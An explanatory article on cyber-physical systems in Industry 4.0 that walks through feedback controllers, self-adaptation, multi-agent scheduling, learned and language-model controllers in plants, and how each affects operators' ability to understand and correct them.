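# Cyber-physical systems in Industry 4.0 and human oversight of them

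## What cyber-physical systems are and why Industry 4.0 is built on them

A cyber-physical system (CPS) connects computers and networks to a physical process, such as heating an oven or moving a robot arm. The computers act on the process and respond to changes in it. Factories, power grids and cars all contain such systems. Industry 4.0, a programme that began in Germany in 2011, aims to build whole factories, and chains of factories, out of them. The people who run those factories remain responsible for what the machines do. Human oversight is their ability to understand what a system is doing, notice problems, and correct or stop the system in time. This becomes harder as machines take more of their instructions from other machines.

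### The feedback loop

The term "cyber-physical systems" dates from 2006. Histories of the field usually credit it to Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation, according to *Cyber-Physical Systems and Internet of Things* (Greer, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2006), a position paper for the foundation's workshop on the subject that October, the Berkeley computer scientist Edward Lee defined these systems as "integrations of computation with physical processes". In most of them, he wrote, networked embedded computers monitor and control a physical process through a feedback loop, so the computation and the process affect each other.

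An electric oven that hardens the paint on metal parts might have to stay at 200 degrees Celsius. A sensor measures the air temperature. A controller, here a small program, compares the reading with the set-point, the target value of 200. It then sends a command to an actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, which here is a power switch for the heating elements. The elements warm the air, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats, perhaps ten times a second.

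The simplest useful rule for the controller is a proportional one:

power = K × (set-point − measured temperature)

With K at 4 percent of full power per degree, a reading of 190 degrees gives 40 percent power and a reading of 195 gives 20 percent. If someone opens the door to load cold parts and the air drops to 180, the controller automatically raises power to 80 percent.

The rule has a flaw, though. At exactly 200 degrees it orders no heat at all, so the oven cools and settles somewhere below its target. If the walls lose as much heat as 20 percent power supplies, it settles at 195. Nobody could work out that number from the program alone, or from the oven alone. (Engineers cure the flaw by adding a second term that grows for as long as the error lasts.)

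### Embedded computers and the Internet of Things

The oven's controller is an embedded computer, which is a computer built into a product to run it. Such computers are old and very common. *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2011), a position paper from acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, reported that about 98 percent of all microprocessors were embedded. Lee pointed out that most embedded systems were closed boxes that exposed none of their computing to the outside, and that the radical change would come from networking them.

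acatech illustrated the change with an airbag and a road junction. An airbag's computer responds to its own sensors and nothing else. An intelligent junction uses traffic-jam alerts that come from far beyond it. By the letter of Lee's definition the closed oven arguably counts as a cyber-physical system already, so the difference is one of degree. But the interesting cases, and the ones that trouble an operator, start when the production schedule, the energy meter and the paint line upstream can all change the oven's set-point.

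The border between cyber-physical systems and the Internet of Things is harder to draw, and probably not worth much effort. The term "Internet of Things" came from people in networking and information technology, whose early definitions centred on trackable objects. "Cyber-physical" came from computer science and systems engineering, where control mattered more. Greer and colleagues collected 31 published definitions of one term and 30 of the other, and found the recent ones largely interchangeable. They also reviewed 11 publications that tried to separate the two by control, platform, use of the internet or the role of people, and concluded that these tests give no reliable dividing line. The terms still differ in emphasis. A radio tag that reports where a crate is fits the older idea of the Internet of Things, while an oven that changes its heat when the crate arrives is plainly cyber-physical.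 Plant engineers also use the term "operational technology", which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) applies to programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment.

### Why the software is hard to build

An ordinary program is correct if it gives the right answer. A control program also has to give the answer on time, and the usual programming languages have no way to state that requirement. Two years after the workshop, Lee illustrated this with the language C in *Cyber Physical Systems*. A C program can execute exactly as written and still miss its deadline, because nothing in the language refers to time. If the air in the oven warms by half a degree per second and each reading reaches the controller eight seconds late, the heater responds to a temperature four degrees below the real one. That delay is tolerable in an oven but may not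 be in a robot arm.

Processor designers have made timing less predictable in exchange for speed. Caches keep recently used data close to the processor, and speculative execution starts on instructions before the processor has established that it needs them. Both techniques raise the average speed but make it nearly impossible to predict how long a particular piece of code will take. According to Lee, hardware can signal an event with nanosecond precision, but software typically responds with only millisecond precision.

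In one of his examples, a manufacturer that plans to produce an aircraft with computer-run flight controls for 50 years has to buy 50 years' worth of microprocessors at once, all from the same production line. A newer chip could change the timing and force the company to certify the software again.

The other difficulty is that many things happen at once in a factory. Programmers usually handle this with threads, which are sequences of instructions that a computer runs in overlapping fashion, in an order that can differ from one run to the next. Suppose one thread checks that the guard on a press is shut and then starts the stroke, while another thread opens the guard whenever a part is ready. The threads nearly always run without conflict, but once in a great many cycles the guard opens between the check and the stroke. Testers can easily miss such a fault because it may not appear in a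 month of trials. A real press should have a separate interlock to protect against this.

Lee blamed threads rather than programmers. He argued that people reason about simultaneous events all the time, as they must to cross a road, but that threads do not resemble the simultaneity of the physical world.

All this was tolerable when software ran in closed boxes, because engineers could test a small program on a bench until they trusted it and then seal it up. That approach fails on a network, where message delays vary and nobody can test the software under every condition that the rest of the network might produce. Lee concluded that better testing and design tools would help but would not be enough, and that computer science would have to rebuild its basic concepts to include time. This was a position paper, and industry may not have needed so drastic a remedy. Specialised factory networks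 already existed in 2006, although Lee noted that they typically had to stay within a small area.

The design principle he drew from the problem is harder to dispute. Engineers should make each component as predictable as is feasible, and the level above has to compensate for any unpredictability that remains. In a factory, a person often has to compensate for the software in this way.

### How the idea reached the factory

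Geisberger and Broy (2015), in *Living in a networked world*, the English edition of a study that acatech had published in German in 2012, described cyber-physical systems by five properties, each building on the one before:

1. Sensors and actuators tie the physical and the digital world together.
2. Separate systems combine into larger ones whose boundaries shift.
3. The systems adjust to their surroundings and act partly on their own.
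4. Several systems share control, and control can move between them.
5. People and systems cooperate extensively.

In their account, each step also makes the systems harder to engineer and to design for users. The third step includes self-adaptation, in which a system changes its own settings or structure while running.

In their factory scenario, the only people who make decisions are the Müllers, a family designing a kitchen online. Software searches the suppliers' plants for a combination that meets the price and delivery date. After the orders have gone out, the Müllers change their minds about the worktop. The software finds a plant that can carry out the different process, quotes a new price and date, and passes on the change once the family confirms it. Later a raw material runs short. The substitute material transmits its properties to the manufacturing system, which has never processed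 it before, so the system loads suitable settings from a database and production continues without delay.

Geisberger and Broy described the shift as a move from central planning to decentralised optimisation, in which workpieces, machines and conveyors determine the flow of work through automated negotiation. This was a scenario, and no plant had done all of it.

The Industry-Science Research Alliance, which advised the German government, launched the Industry 4.0 initiative in January 2011, and the government adopted it that November. The initiative's working group published its final report, *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig, 2013), in April 2013. The report presented cyber-physical systems as the basis of a fourth industrial revolution, after those based on mechanisation, electrically powered mass production and electronics.

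Industry 4.0 was built on cyber-physical systems mainly for commercial reasons. A conventional production line makes money by turning out the same product repeatedly. Kagermann and colleagues wanted factories that could make a single item at a profit, accept a changed order during production and cope with a supplier's sudden failure. This requires a machine's instructions to change from one workpiece to the next, so the machine needs sensors to identify each workpiece and a network to deliver the new instructions. A machine with both is more or less by definition a cyber-physical system.

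One of their more convincing examples is a car-body line with laser welding that used about 45,000 kilowatt-hours a week. It used 12 percent of that energy during breaks in production, when the robots, extractors and lasers were idle but still switched on. Shutting them down in a coordinated way would cut the weekly total to about 40,000 kilowatt-hours.

In January 2013, three trade associations surveyed 278 companies, mostly machinery and plant manufacturers. Only 33 said they were putting Industry 4.0 into practice. The companies ranked standardisation as the greatest challenge, followed by the organisation of work.

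### What the 2013 report promised workers

Kagermann and colleagues promised that assistance systems would take over routine tasks and free employees for creative work. They also promised that older workers could stay productive for longer, and that employees would have more say over their workload and a better balance between work and private life. Wahlster, who headed the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, added that machines would adapt to human needs, not the other way round. Later programmes called Operator 4.0 and Industry 5.0 took up much the same hopes.

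Despite its optimism, the working group warned that employees could experience "a loss of control and a sense of alienation" as work moved onto screens, that they might overwork themselves, and that semi-skilled workers in particular could lose their jobs. Smart factories were supposed to make complexity manageable for the people inside them, yet the group also thought it very likely that all employees would face much higher demands in handling complexity and abstraction, a tension it never quite resolved.

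Its answer was that the scientists and managers who design the factory decide this, not the technology. The same system can be used to police every detail of a person's work or to provide open information on which people base their own decisions. This seems right, but these were forecasts from a group that included many equipment makers and software companies, though a representative of the metalworkers' union IG Metall was also on the core writing team.

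### The layers of factory control

Factories have traditionally arranged their control in layers. Kagermann and colleagues listed five, and for the paint oven they would look roughly like this:

| Level | Typical equipment or software | Its part in running the oven |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, power switch | Measures the temperature, turns the heat up or down |
| Machine control | Programmable logic controller, a rugged computer for one machine or group of machines | Holds the oven at 200 degrees |
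| Plant supervision | Control-room screens and alarms, often under the name SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) | Displays the temperature and lets an operator change the set-point |
| Production execution | Manufacturing execution system | Puts the batches in order |
| Corporate planning | Enterprise resource planning software | Sets how many parts the company makes this month |

The levels at the bottom of the table operate in fractions of a second, and those at the top in days or weeks. In the classic arrangement, each level exchanges data only with its neighbours, so orders move down and reports move up one level at a time. This is slow and rigid. It also means that an order from the planning office normally passes through the operator's level before it reaches a machine.

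Industry 4.0 deliberately loosens the arrangement. Vertical integration, as Kagermann and colleagues called it, links the software at all levels, so that a signal from a single sensor can reach the planning system directly. Horizontal integration links software across the stages of production and between companies. The structure of the factory would also no longer be fixed in advance. Engineers would write configuration rules, and software would use them to arrange machines, data and communication to suit each case.

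In such a plant, the paint line can send the oven a batch that needs 190 degrees, along with the new set-point, and planning software can cut the oven's power during a break. Neither change has to pass through plant supervision. Unless a designer has routed a copy of the new set-point to the operator's screen, the operator learns of it by watching the temperature fall. Kagermann and colleagues saw at least part of this problem, since they wanted foremen and operators trained in how such reconfiguration affects the way the plant runs.

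The old layers still exist. The working group expected existing plants to stay in use for a considerable time and recommended upgrading them step by step, so operators have old and new machines side by side.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model of a machine or plant, updated with live data. A twin of an oven starts from readings of that particular oven, with its ageing door seal and the parts now inside it, and recalculates as new readings come in. An ordinary simulation starts from assumed values and shows what an oven of that design would do.

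Kagermann and colleagues described something close to a digital twin under the name "explanatory models". Engineers had used these models mostly to check their designs. The group wrote that in future they would use them mainly during production, to confirm that it was running smoothly, detect wear without stopping the machine and predict failures. If the oven's twin calculates that 40 percent power should bring the air to 200 degrees within ten minutes, but the real air reaches only 192, something has changed, perhaps a heating element or the seal. An operator could also test a new set-point on the twin before risking a batch of parts.

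A digital twin is only as good as its model. Kagermann and colleagues conceded that for some processes, such as chemical interactions during production, suitable models did not exist or were hard to formalize. Models also cost money upfront and save it only later, which suits a car maker better than a workshop that builds one-off machines. A mismatch between the twin and the oven does not by itself show which one is wrong.

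### The operator's job

A worker who adjusts an oven's heat by hand is its controller. Once a program makes the adjustments, the worker's job becomes supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automatic controllers, monitors them, and intervenes when something goes wrong. The 2013 report described much the same work, with employees using targets to "control, regulate and configure" networks of machines. One operator can supervise many ovens this way, mostly through screens. Geisberger and Broy treated shared control, in which a person and a machine act on the same process together, as a separate challenge.

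Engineers distinguish two supervisory roles. A person *in the loop* has to act before the system can continue. For example, an oven's software proposes a new set-point and waits for the operator to approve it. A person *on the loop* watches the system run and may step in. In this case, the software changes the set-point and displays the change, and the operator can reverse it.

The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, whether because they are distracted, unsure or at the other end of the hall. The change then goes ahead if the operator is on the loop, but not if the operator is in the loop. Keeping a person in the loop is therefore often safer for a decision like this one, but a batch can spoil while the software waits for approval, and nobody can approve ten heating commands a second.

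Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on the decision, so the same person can be in the loop for a new recipe and on the loop for the temperature within the same hour. In the kitchen scenario, the Müllers are in the loop because the new worktop needs their confirmation. Anyone standing beside the machine when the substitute material arrives is on the loop at best, because the new settings load without anyone's approval.

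## How a production system changes its own behaviour while running

In the kitchen scenario, a machine that has never processed the substitute material loads new settings and carries on. This is a mild form of self-adaptation, or adaptation for short. Stronger forms revise the control rule or move work between machines. Tavčar and Horváth (2019), in *A Review of the Principles of Designing Smart Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish two cycles. In the basic control cycle, the system senses, monitors, adjusts and actuates, as the paint oven's controller does. In the enhancement cycle, the system reasons, learns, adapts and evolves, acting on the basic control cycle rather than directly on the oven.

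An operator can follow the basic cycle on a temperature display, but the enhancement cycle changes how the oven will respond next time, and that change may not appear on any display.

### Fixed controllers

The proportional rule left the paint oven at 195 degrees when its target was 200. The cure is a second term that adds up past errors, which gives the proportional-integral formula:

power = K × e + Kᵢ × ∫ e dt

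Here e is the error (set-point minus measured temperature), and the integral is the running total of the error since the controller started. Suppose K is 4 percent of full power per degree, as before, and Kᵢ is 0.02 percent per degree per second. While the oven is 5 degrees too cold, the second term adds another 0.1 percent of power every second. It stops growing only when the error reaches zero. By then the running total is 1,000 degree-seconds, equivalent to 5 degrees for 200 seconds, and the second term alone supplies the 20 percent of power that the walls lose.

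Many industrial controllers add a third term that responds to how fast the error is changing, which makes them proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, traces the method to a 1922 proposal by Nicolas Minorsky. It also acknowledges that PID control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once or the target changes often, and that operators then have to take over by hand.

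None of this counts as adaptation, because the controller constantly changes the power but leaves K, Kᵢ and the set-point as people set them. The operator sees the set-point, the temperature and the power, and with some experience can predict the power from the other two. If the door seal starts to leak and the oven needs 30 percent power instead of 20, the second term grows until the air is back at 200 degrees, so anyone who watches only the temperature will think the oven is fine.

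### Self-tuning controllers

K and Kᵢ suit the oven as it was on the day an engineer chose them. Heating elements wear out, though, and loads vary. A self-tuning controller estimates how strongly the process responds to it and recalculates its own gain, the number that turns an error into a correction. Take another, simpler heater, whose controller changes the power in steps and lets the temperature settle after each one. Its rule might be:

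gain = 0.5 / estimated process response

correction = gain × error

The process response is the number of degrees the air gains for each extra percent of heating. At 2 °C per percent, the gain is 0.25, so an error of 10 °C produces a correction of 2.5 percent. If the heating elements wear and the response halves to 1 °C per percent, the gain doubles to 0.5 and the same error produces a correction of 5 percent. In both cases the air warms by 5 °C, half the error, which is the purpose of the 0.5 in the formula. After the wear, a controller with a fixed gain would still add 2.5 percent and remove only a quarter of the error.

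The controller makes the estimate by changing the power and dividing the resulting change in temperature by the change in power. A single result can be misleading, for example if somebody opens the door at that moment, so the controller moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new result. If it moves a fifth of the way each time and the new results are all 1, the estimate falls from 2 to 1.8, then to 1.64, and after ten steps it is still 1.11. The gain therefore lags behind the wear. While the heater holds a steady temperature, the power doesn't change, so the controller can't update its estimate.

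A loose thermometer can also make the controller double its gain. If the thermometer registers only half of each temperature rise, the controller arrives at the same estimate as it would with worn elements, but the air gets hotter than the thermometer shows.

The operator's screen still shows the set-point, temperature and power level, but it shows the gain only if a designer chose to include it. Without the gain, an operator who has learned that a 10-degree shortfall brings 2.5 percent more heat will eventually see it bring 5 percent, and cannot tell whether the heating elements, the thermometer or the program caused the change.

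### Model predictive control

The controllers described so far respond to errors that have already happened. Model predictive control uses a model of the process to calculate the effect of future actions, and picks the best series of them. For the paint oven it could look 30 minutes ahead in one-minute steps and solve this problem:

minimise Σ (predicted temperature − set-point)² + w × Σ (change in power)²

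subject to these limits:

- power stays between 0 and 100 percent
- power changes by at most 2 percentage points per minute
- the predicted temperature never exceeds 210 degrees

The first line is the objective, which penalises being off target and changing power abruptly. The weight w sets how much the second penalty matters relative to the first. The limits are constraints that the solution may not break, even if breaking them would improve the objective. The controller calculates all 30 changes in power but carries out only the first. A minute later it takes a new reading and solves the whole problem again, so errors in the model do not accumulate for half an hour.

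A single step on the simpler heater shows the trade-off. The error is 10 °C, and each percent of extra power raises the temperature by 2 °C. If c is the change in power in percent, the controller minimises (10 − 2c)² + w × c². With w at 0, the best change is 5 percent, which removes the whole error. With w at 4, it is 2.5 percent. If a constraint limits each change to 2 percent, the best change is 2 percent in both cases.

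Unlike a PI controller, a predictive controller can respond to a disturbance before it happens. If the production schedule contains a cold batch due in ten minutes, the controller can start raising the power now, because raising it by 2 points per minute would be too slow once the batch arrived. This looks odd to an operator who cannot see the forecast, because the power is rising while the temperature is exactly on target.

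In process plants, this kind of control is usually called advanced process control. Yokogawa describes it as using a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and pass set-points to the PID loops in real time. The set-point that the operator used to enter now visibly moves by itself. The method works less well when the plant stops behaving like its model, which happens when fluids vaporise rapidly, the composition of the material changes a lot, or somebody has altered the machinery.

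### The MAPE-K loop

A self-adaptive system can change many settings together, as well as how its parts are arranged. Its standard design is the MAPE-K loop, in which the system monitors, analyses, plans and executes using shared knowledge. The loop goes back to 2003 work by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess on autonomic computing, an IBM initiative inspired by the part of the nervous system that runs the body without conscious effort.

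Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, divides such a system in two. The managed system does the actual work, and the managing system watches it and changes it. In a paint shop, the managed system could be two 100-kilowatt ovens with their controllers and a conveyor, and the managing system a program that has to get every batch out on time with as little energy as possible. One round of the loop might go like this:

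1. Monitor: the program collects temperatures, power levels and the queue of batches. It records that oven 1 needs 35 percent power to hold 200 degrees, where it used to need 20.
2. Analyse: it compares this with the energy goal, finds that oven 1 misses it, and lists the options. The shop can carry on as it is or move the work to oven 2, which is cold.
3. Plan: it picks an option and puts the necessary steps in order. To move the work, it has to warm oven 2, let oven 1 finish the parts inside it, switch the conveyor and then turn oven 1 off.
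4. Execute: it sends the commands to the controllers and the conveyor.

The knowledge is a store that all four steps share. It holds the goals, models of both ovens and records of what has happened.

The program's choice depends on which effects of a change it considers. Moving the work saves 15 kilowatts, the difference between 35 and 20 percent. If warming oven 2 takes 25 kilowatt-hours, the move saves energy overall only when the work lasts more than an hour and 40 minutes. According to Mahdavi Hezavehi, most published methods consider only the expected benefit of a change. A program using such a method would move a one-hour batch and waste energy. Other methods also consider the resources a change uses and the delay before it takes effect. Very few estimate the risk, such as the chance that the paint will come out soft because nobody has calibrated oven 2's thermometer for a year.

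To someone in the control room, the system appears to have shut down a working oven. The oven's temperature was correct throughout, and the reason for the shutdown, the 35 percent figure, is in the knowledge store. Some designs let a person carry out one of the steps or approve the plan before the system acts on it.

It is unclear how many factories work this way. Mahdavi Hezavehi's essay cites a large 2023 survey as evidence that industry widely uses the principles, but the essay's examples are systems such as web servers, sensor networks, small drones and an underwater vehicle. Tavčar and Horváth reviewed more than 500 publications and found very few that described a really smart cyber-physical system by their strict definition, and many that dealt only with software. They also cite a count in which 95.1 percent of publications on Industry 4.0 presented laboratory experiments and 4.9 percent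 an industrial application. Those figures are from before 2019 and have probably changed since.

### Machines that negotiate

In a multi-agent system, each machine and each order has its own agent, a program that pursues a goal and exchanges messages with other agents. There is no central program like the one that decides for both ovens in the paint shop. The automated negotiation in the kitchen scenario works this way.

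*The MAS4AI framework for human-centered agile and smart manufacturing* (Sidorenko, Motsch and colleagues, 2023) builds on the holon, an idea from the early 1990s. A holon is an agent together with whatever it represents, such as a machine. Holons can contain other holons, as a plant contains a paint line and the line contains an oven. This nesting provides a way to settle conflicts between agents with equal standing. Each group of holons has rules of interaction that limit what a member may do on its own.

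Agents commonly find each other through a directory of available services and distribute the work by auction. For example, an order of 40 brackets might have to finish baking at 190 degrees by 3:00 p.m. The order's agent sends a request to the ovens' agents. Oven A's agent calculates that it could finish by 2:40 using 30 kilowatt-hours. Oven B's agent offers 2:20 and 45 kilowatt-hours. Oven C is running at 200 degrees all day, so its agent does not bid. This shop's rule is to choose the bid that uses the least energy and meets the deadline, so oven A gets the job.

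At one o'clock oven A's heating fails. The order's agent reopens the auction, and oven B wins. B then has no room for a 200-degree batch it had already accepted, so that batch's agent starts its own auction and ends up with oven C. One fault has changed the work of three ovens, perhaps within seconds, without an order from any planner or operator.

*Industrial autonomous systems*, a survey of definitions (Müller, Müller and colleagues, 2021), uses "self-organization" for a system that adapts by changing its own structure, and notes that other fields understand the term differently. In the example, the structure is the assignment of batches to ovens. The person beside oven B sees that the next job has changed, but the explanation is spread across messages between four or five programs, and no single program contains all of it.

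Sidorenko and colleagues acknowledge that workers do not easily understand how a coalition of agents behaves as a whole, partly because of the notation. Engineers can describe each agent with a Petri net, a diagram of states and transitions that allows formal checks, but people cannot read the combined nets of several agents. The group therefore chose behaviour trees, which break a task into a hierarchy of steps and conditions and were designed to be intuitive. They also give each worker a digital representative, with a description of the worker's skills that the other agents can use. The framework was a prototype without a final evaluation, so it remains unknown whether workers understand it better.

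An auction only assigns a job to a machine. Carrying out the job still requires many sensors and actuators to work in exact time with each other.

### Controllers learned by reinforcement learning

In all of these designs an engineer writes the rule, even if the program later adjusts the numbers in it. With reinforcement learning, a program arrives at the rule by trial and error. It takes the sensor readings, tries an action and receives a score, called the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the mapping from readings to actions, so as to raise the total it can expect:

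maximise the expected value of r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the oven, the reward could be minus the squared temperature error, minus a penalty for the energy used. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed a learning algorithm for chemical plants with Yokogawa, called the design of the reward the key to the method. This seems right, because the engineer now defines only what counts as good performance and no longer decides what the controller does at 195 degrees.

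Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR had a controller learn in a simulator because trial and error is a bad idea in a live chemical plant. Their project ran from August 2020 to February 2022 with a Japanese government subsidy. The controller was for a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point, and the two substances in it boiled at nearly the same temperature. The controller had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Sudden changes in air temperature from rain or snow could upset the column. PID and advanced process control had failed to control it, so experienced operators set the valves by hand, day and night.

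The companies built a model of the plant from its design data and used it to train a policy with the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). They checked the policy against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. They connected it to the column only after these checks, and kept the plant's existing safety interlocks in force.

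The controller ran without a break for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The product met its standards and went to customers. Operators monitored the process and, in the companies' words, "basically, no human intervention was required". The field test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. In March 2023, after almost a year of testing, Yokogawa (2023) and the column's new owner, ENEOS Materials, announced that the plant would formally adopt the controller. Over that year, it had kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and had used 40 percent less steam than manual control.

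These are the companies' own figures, and they compare the controller with operators who turned valves by hand. They do not show how a learned controller would perform against a better conventional one, if anyone could build it. The job was also narrow, as the controller ran two valves, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote for a French news site.

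According to Yokogawa's second announcement, engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and the same control model stayed in use afterwards. Yokogawa reasonably presented this as proof of robustness, but it also suggests that the controller was not adapting in production. It had learned in the simulator, and from then on its policy was apparently as fixed as a PI formula, though much harder to read. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's advantages, but the reported results cover quality, yield, energy and workload, and include no test of whether operators could predict how the controller would move the valves.

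Use of the algorithm has since spread. *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account from Yokogawa, describes control by the algorithm at ENEOS Materials as everyday practice. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reported that several coordinated FKDPP controllers directly run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This stage uses solvents called amines to wash carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. Cook (2025) reported savings of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in electric power. OGN News' *Aramco, Yokogawa deploy AI agents at gas plant* added that the controllers had trained on a plant simulator and that operators now intervene less. All these reports relay Yokogawa's announcements, so they amount to one source.

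Learned control became an ordinary product feature on 19 November 2026 with a new version of CENTUM, Yokogawa's main plant control system. Yokogawa announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) that this version would include AI functions as standard. Le Fil IA reported that the learned policy runs as a block in the same device as the ordinary control loops, and that operators follow it from their usual workstation as they would a PID loop. Operators therefore don't need retraining, but the familiar display now shows the output of a rule that nobody can work out from the error and the gain. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, which indicates how many could adopt the feature, but surely far fewer plants use it.

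### Language-model agents

Yokogawa calls its learned controllers "AI agents", and the programs that bid for batches are also agents. More recently, the word has also come to mean a language model connected to software tools. The model receives a request or an alarm, chooses a tool, such as a database query or a simulation, reads the result and continues until it has an answer or has carried out a task.

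A scale in Yokogawa's 2022 announcement helps to sort these products, although the company drew it up for its own technology. At the low end, AI proposes a set-point and a person decides whether to use it. In the middle, AI enters the set-point into an automatic loop. At the high end, AI moves the valve.

Most of the language-model agents on offer to factories in 2026 seem to be near the low end. *Before The Robot Arrives* (Saifoulline, 2026) argues that a useful factory agent helps engineers find out what could go wrong before they install a machine, rather than approving automation. Emerson, an American maker of control systems, launched agents for its Ovation system in July, and says they let operators resolve problems faster (*Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*, Automation World, 2026).

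NVIDIA (2026), the chip maker, describes the Factory Operations Blueprint, a reference design for a "factory manager" agent that directs more specialised ones. In its main example, cameras on a circuit board assembly line flag a faulty board. One agent then inspects the image again, another sends a robot to carry the board to the repair station, and a third looks for the cause in the machine data and writes a report with its evidence and a recommended correction. The system therefore acts on the board but only gives advice about the process. Developers decide which steps need an operator's review, so the same product can be limited to advice in one factory and act without approval in another. The written report with evidence gives the operator more than any of the earlier designs do, but it arrives after the robot has taken the board away.

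Less use has been reported than announced. NVIDIA demonstrated the robot part in simulation software and was offering the blueprint as early access in November 2026. It names one real plant, the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, which makes more than a thousand different products a year. When a rush order comes in there, agents run simulations that balance costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-ups, then advise a planner, who does not have to query each system by hand. NVIDIA writes that the system "can enable cost savings of up to 20%", which is an upper limit, not a measured result.

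The steelmaker NISCO and the technology company Huawei also report industrial use, according to Automation World's *NISCO And Huawei Scale Industrial AI For Predictive Maintenance* (2026). They combine a large model for the steel industry with digital twins and predictive analytics to improve efficiency, quality and compliance with environmental rules, but the source is a press release. Methods for testing such agents are still under discussion. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reported that a conference in Beijing in early December 2026 held a forum on how well industrial agents work together and how to test their reliability.

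### Four levels of freedom to adapt

Tavčar and Horváth sort cyber-physical systems into four levels by their ability to reason and their freedom to adapt, because a list of techniques does not show how far a given system can depart from its design.

| Level | What the designers settle in advance | What the system can change while running | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The structure and the normal way of operating | Parameters, to a known degree; people deal with faults | A computer-controlled cutting machine that adjusts its speed and feed |
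| 2 | Every mode of control and the logic for choosing between them | Which mode is active | A flight control system with a simple, validated mode and an advanced one |
| 3 | Limits, such as a robot's top speed and working area | Its own control algorithm, inside those limits | A robot that goes on learning how to move throughout its life |
| 4 | The learning method, but no rigid limits | Its control and its structure; a person typically supervises | A swarm of factory robots that choose their own tasks |

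The PI controller is at Level 1. The self-tuning controller is also at Level 1, because its designer knows exactly how the gain will follow the estimate. The MAPE-K program, which chooses between two prepared options, is at Level 2. The learned controller at ENEOS Materials uses the most advanced method of these systems, but if its policy stayed fixed after training, it had no more freedom to adapt than the cutting machine. A language-model agent could be at a higher level. NVIDIA's design includes a persistent memory, so the agent may handle the same alarm differently in June than it did in January. The design also includes access policies that restrict what the agent can reach. Together, these features would put it around Level 3.

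For the people in charge, the important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Level 1 systems, and partly Level 2 systems, do what their specification says, so an operator can in principle learn their behaviour from a manual. At Level 3, the manual can give only the limits of that behaviour. At Level 4, even the designers do not know how the system will adapt or what it will become. Under Müller and colleagues' definition of an industrial autonomous system, even a Level 4 system could set itself intermediate goals but not alter the overall objectives that people gave it.

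Tavčar and Horváth argue that the more freedom a system has to adapt, the more it has to control its own use of resources and selection of modes. They call this principle a paradox, and they inferred it from a handful of cases without measuring it. In 2019 they thought Level 2 was becoming routine in manufacturing, while the theory behind Level 4 was still immature. Safety-critical systems faced an additional obstacle because their approval procedures dated from a time when machines always behaved as they had in engineers' tests.

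## Why connected, adapting machines are hard to predict

Operators can fail to predict what a machine will do even when it cannot adapt. The paint oven's controller follows one short formula, but the oven's behavior also depends on its door seal, the production schedule and other equipment drawing power in the building. Adaptation can add to the difficulties that any large, connected plant already has, but it sometimes reduces them.

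### Where the complexity comes from

In *How to Deal with the Complexity of Future Cyber-Physical Systems?*, Törngren and Grogan (2018) trace the complexity of cyber-physical systems to the environment, the software and its electronics, the physical parts, and the interactions between software and physical parts.

The environment makes these machines harder to predict because nobody designs it. Rain and snow disturbed the distillation column that Yokogawa's learned controller later took over, and a factory's surroundings also include late suppliers, changed orders and people who prop doors open. A more capable system usually has to deal with more of its surroundings. An oven that takes its set-points from the paint line, for example, is also affected by the paint line's errors.

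Software has far more possible states than anyone can list, and it often depends on assumptions about other software. Suppose the oven's program needs a temperature reading every tenth of a second, and an inspection camera on the same network starts sending large images. The readings now arrive late, even though nobody has changed the oven. Old components make prediction harder still, because factories keep using programs that nobody has documented properly or fully understands.

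In machinery, a side effect can be as large as the intended effect. Törngren and Grogan mention friction, which heats two surfaces in contact. A half-metre steel shaft that warms by 20 degrees on a lathe grows by about 0.12 millimetres, enough to spoil a precise fit. Most such effects stay within one machine, but a wrong value in software can reach every machine on the network almost at once.

Connecting software to machinery makes feedback possible, but it also creates dependencies that are not shown on any drawing. Suppose a paint shop's ovens may use 100 kilowatts in total, and each oven's program is set to keep the total at exactly that level. Once a minute, the program reads the shop's total and changes its own oven's power by the full difference from 100. With one oven, this works immediately, since at 120 kilowatts the program cuts 20 and the total is right.

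With two such ovens, both programs cut 20 and the total drops to 80. A minute later both add 20 and it is back at 120, and so on for as long as the shop is open. With three ovens the swings grow, from 20 over to 40 under to 80 over, until the ovens reach their limits. In general, n ovens turn an excess of e kilowatts into

e − n × e = (1 − n) × e

Every program does what its specification requires. The swing appears only when the programs run together, so an engineer who tested each oven alone would never find it. Engineers call this emergent behaviour. *Designing next-generation cyber-physical systems* (Horváth, 2023) cites a research consortium that listed it as a feature of large cyber-physical systems, along with partly independent subsystems and a structure that changes during operation.

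The plant's ability to reorganise itself makes the swing harder to stop. If each program corrects only half the difference, two ovens settle at once. But if the plant later puts four ovens under the same rule, the endless swing returns.

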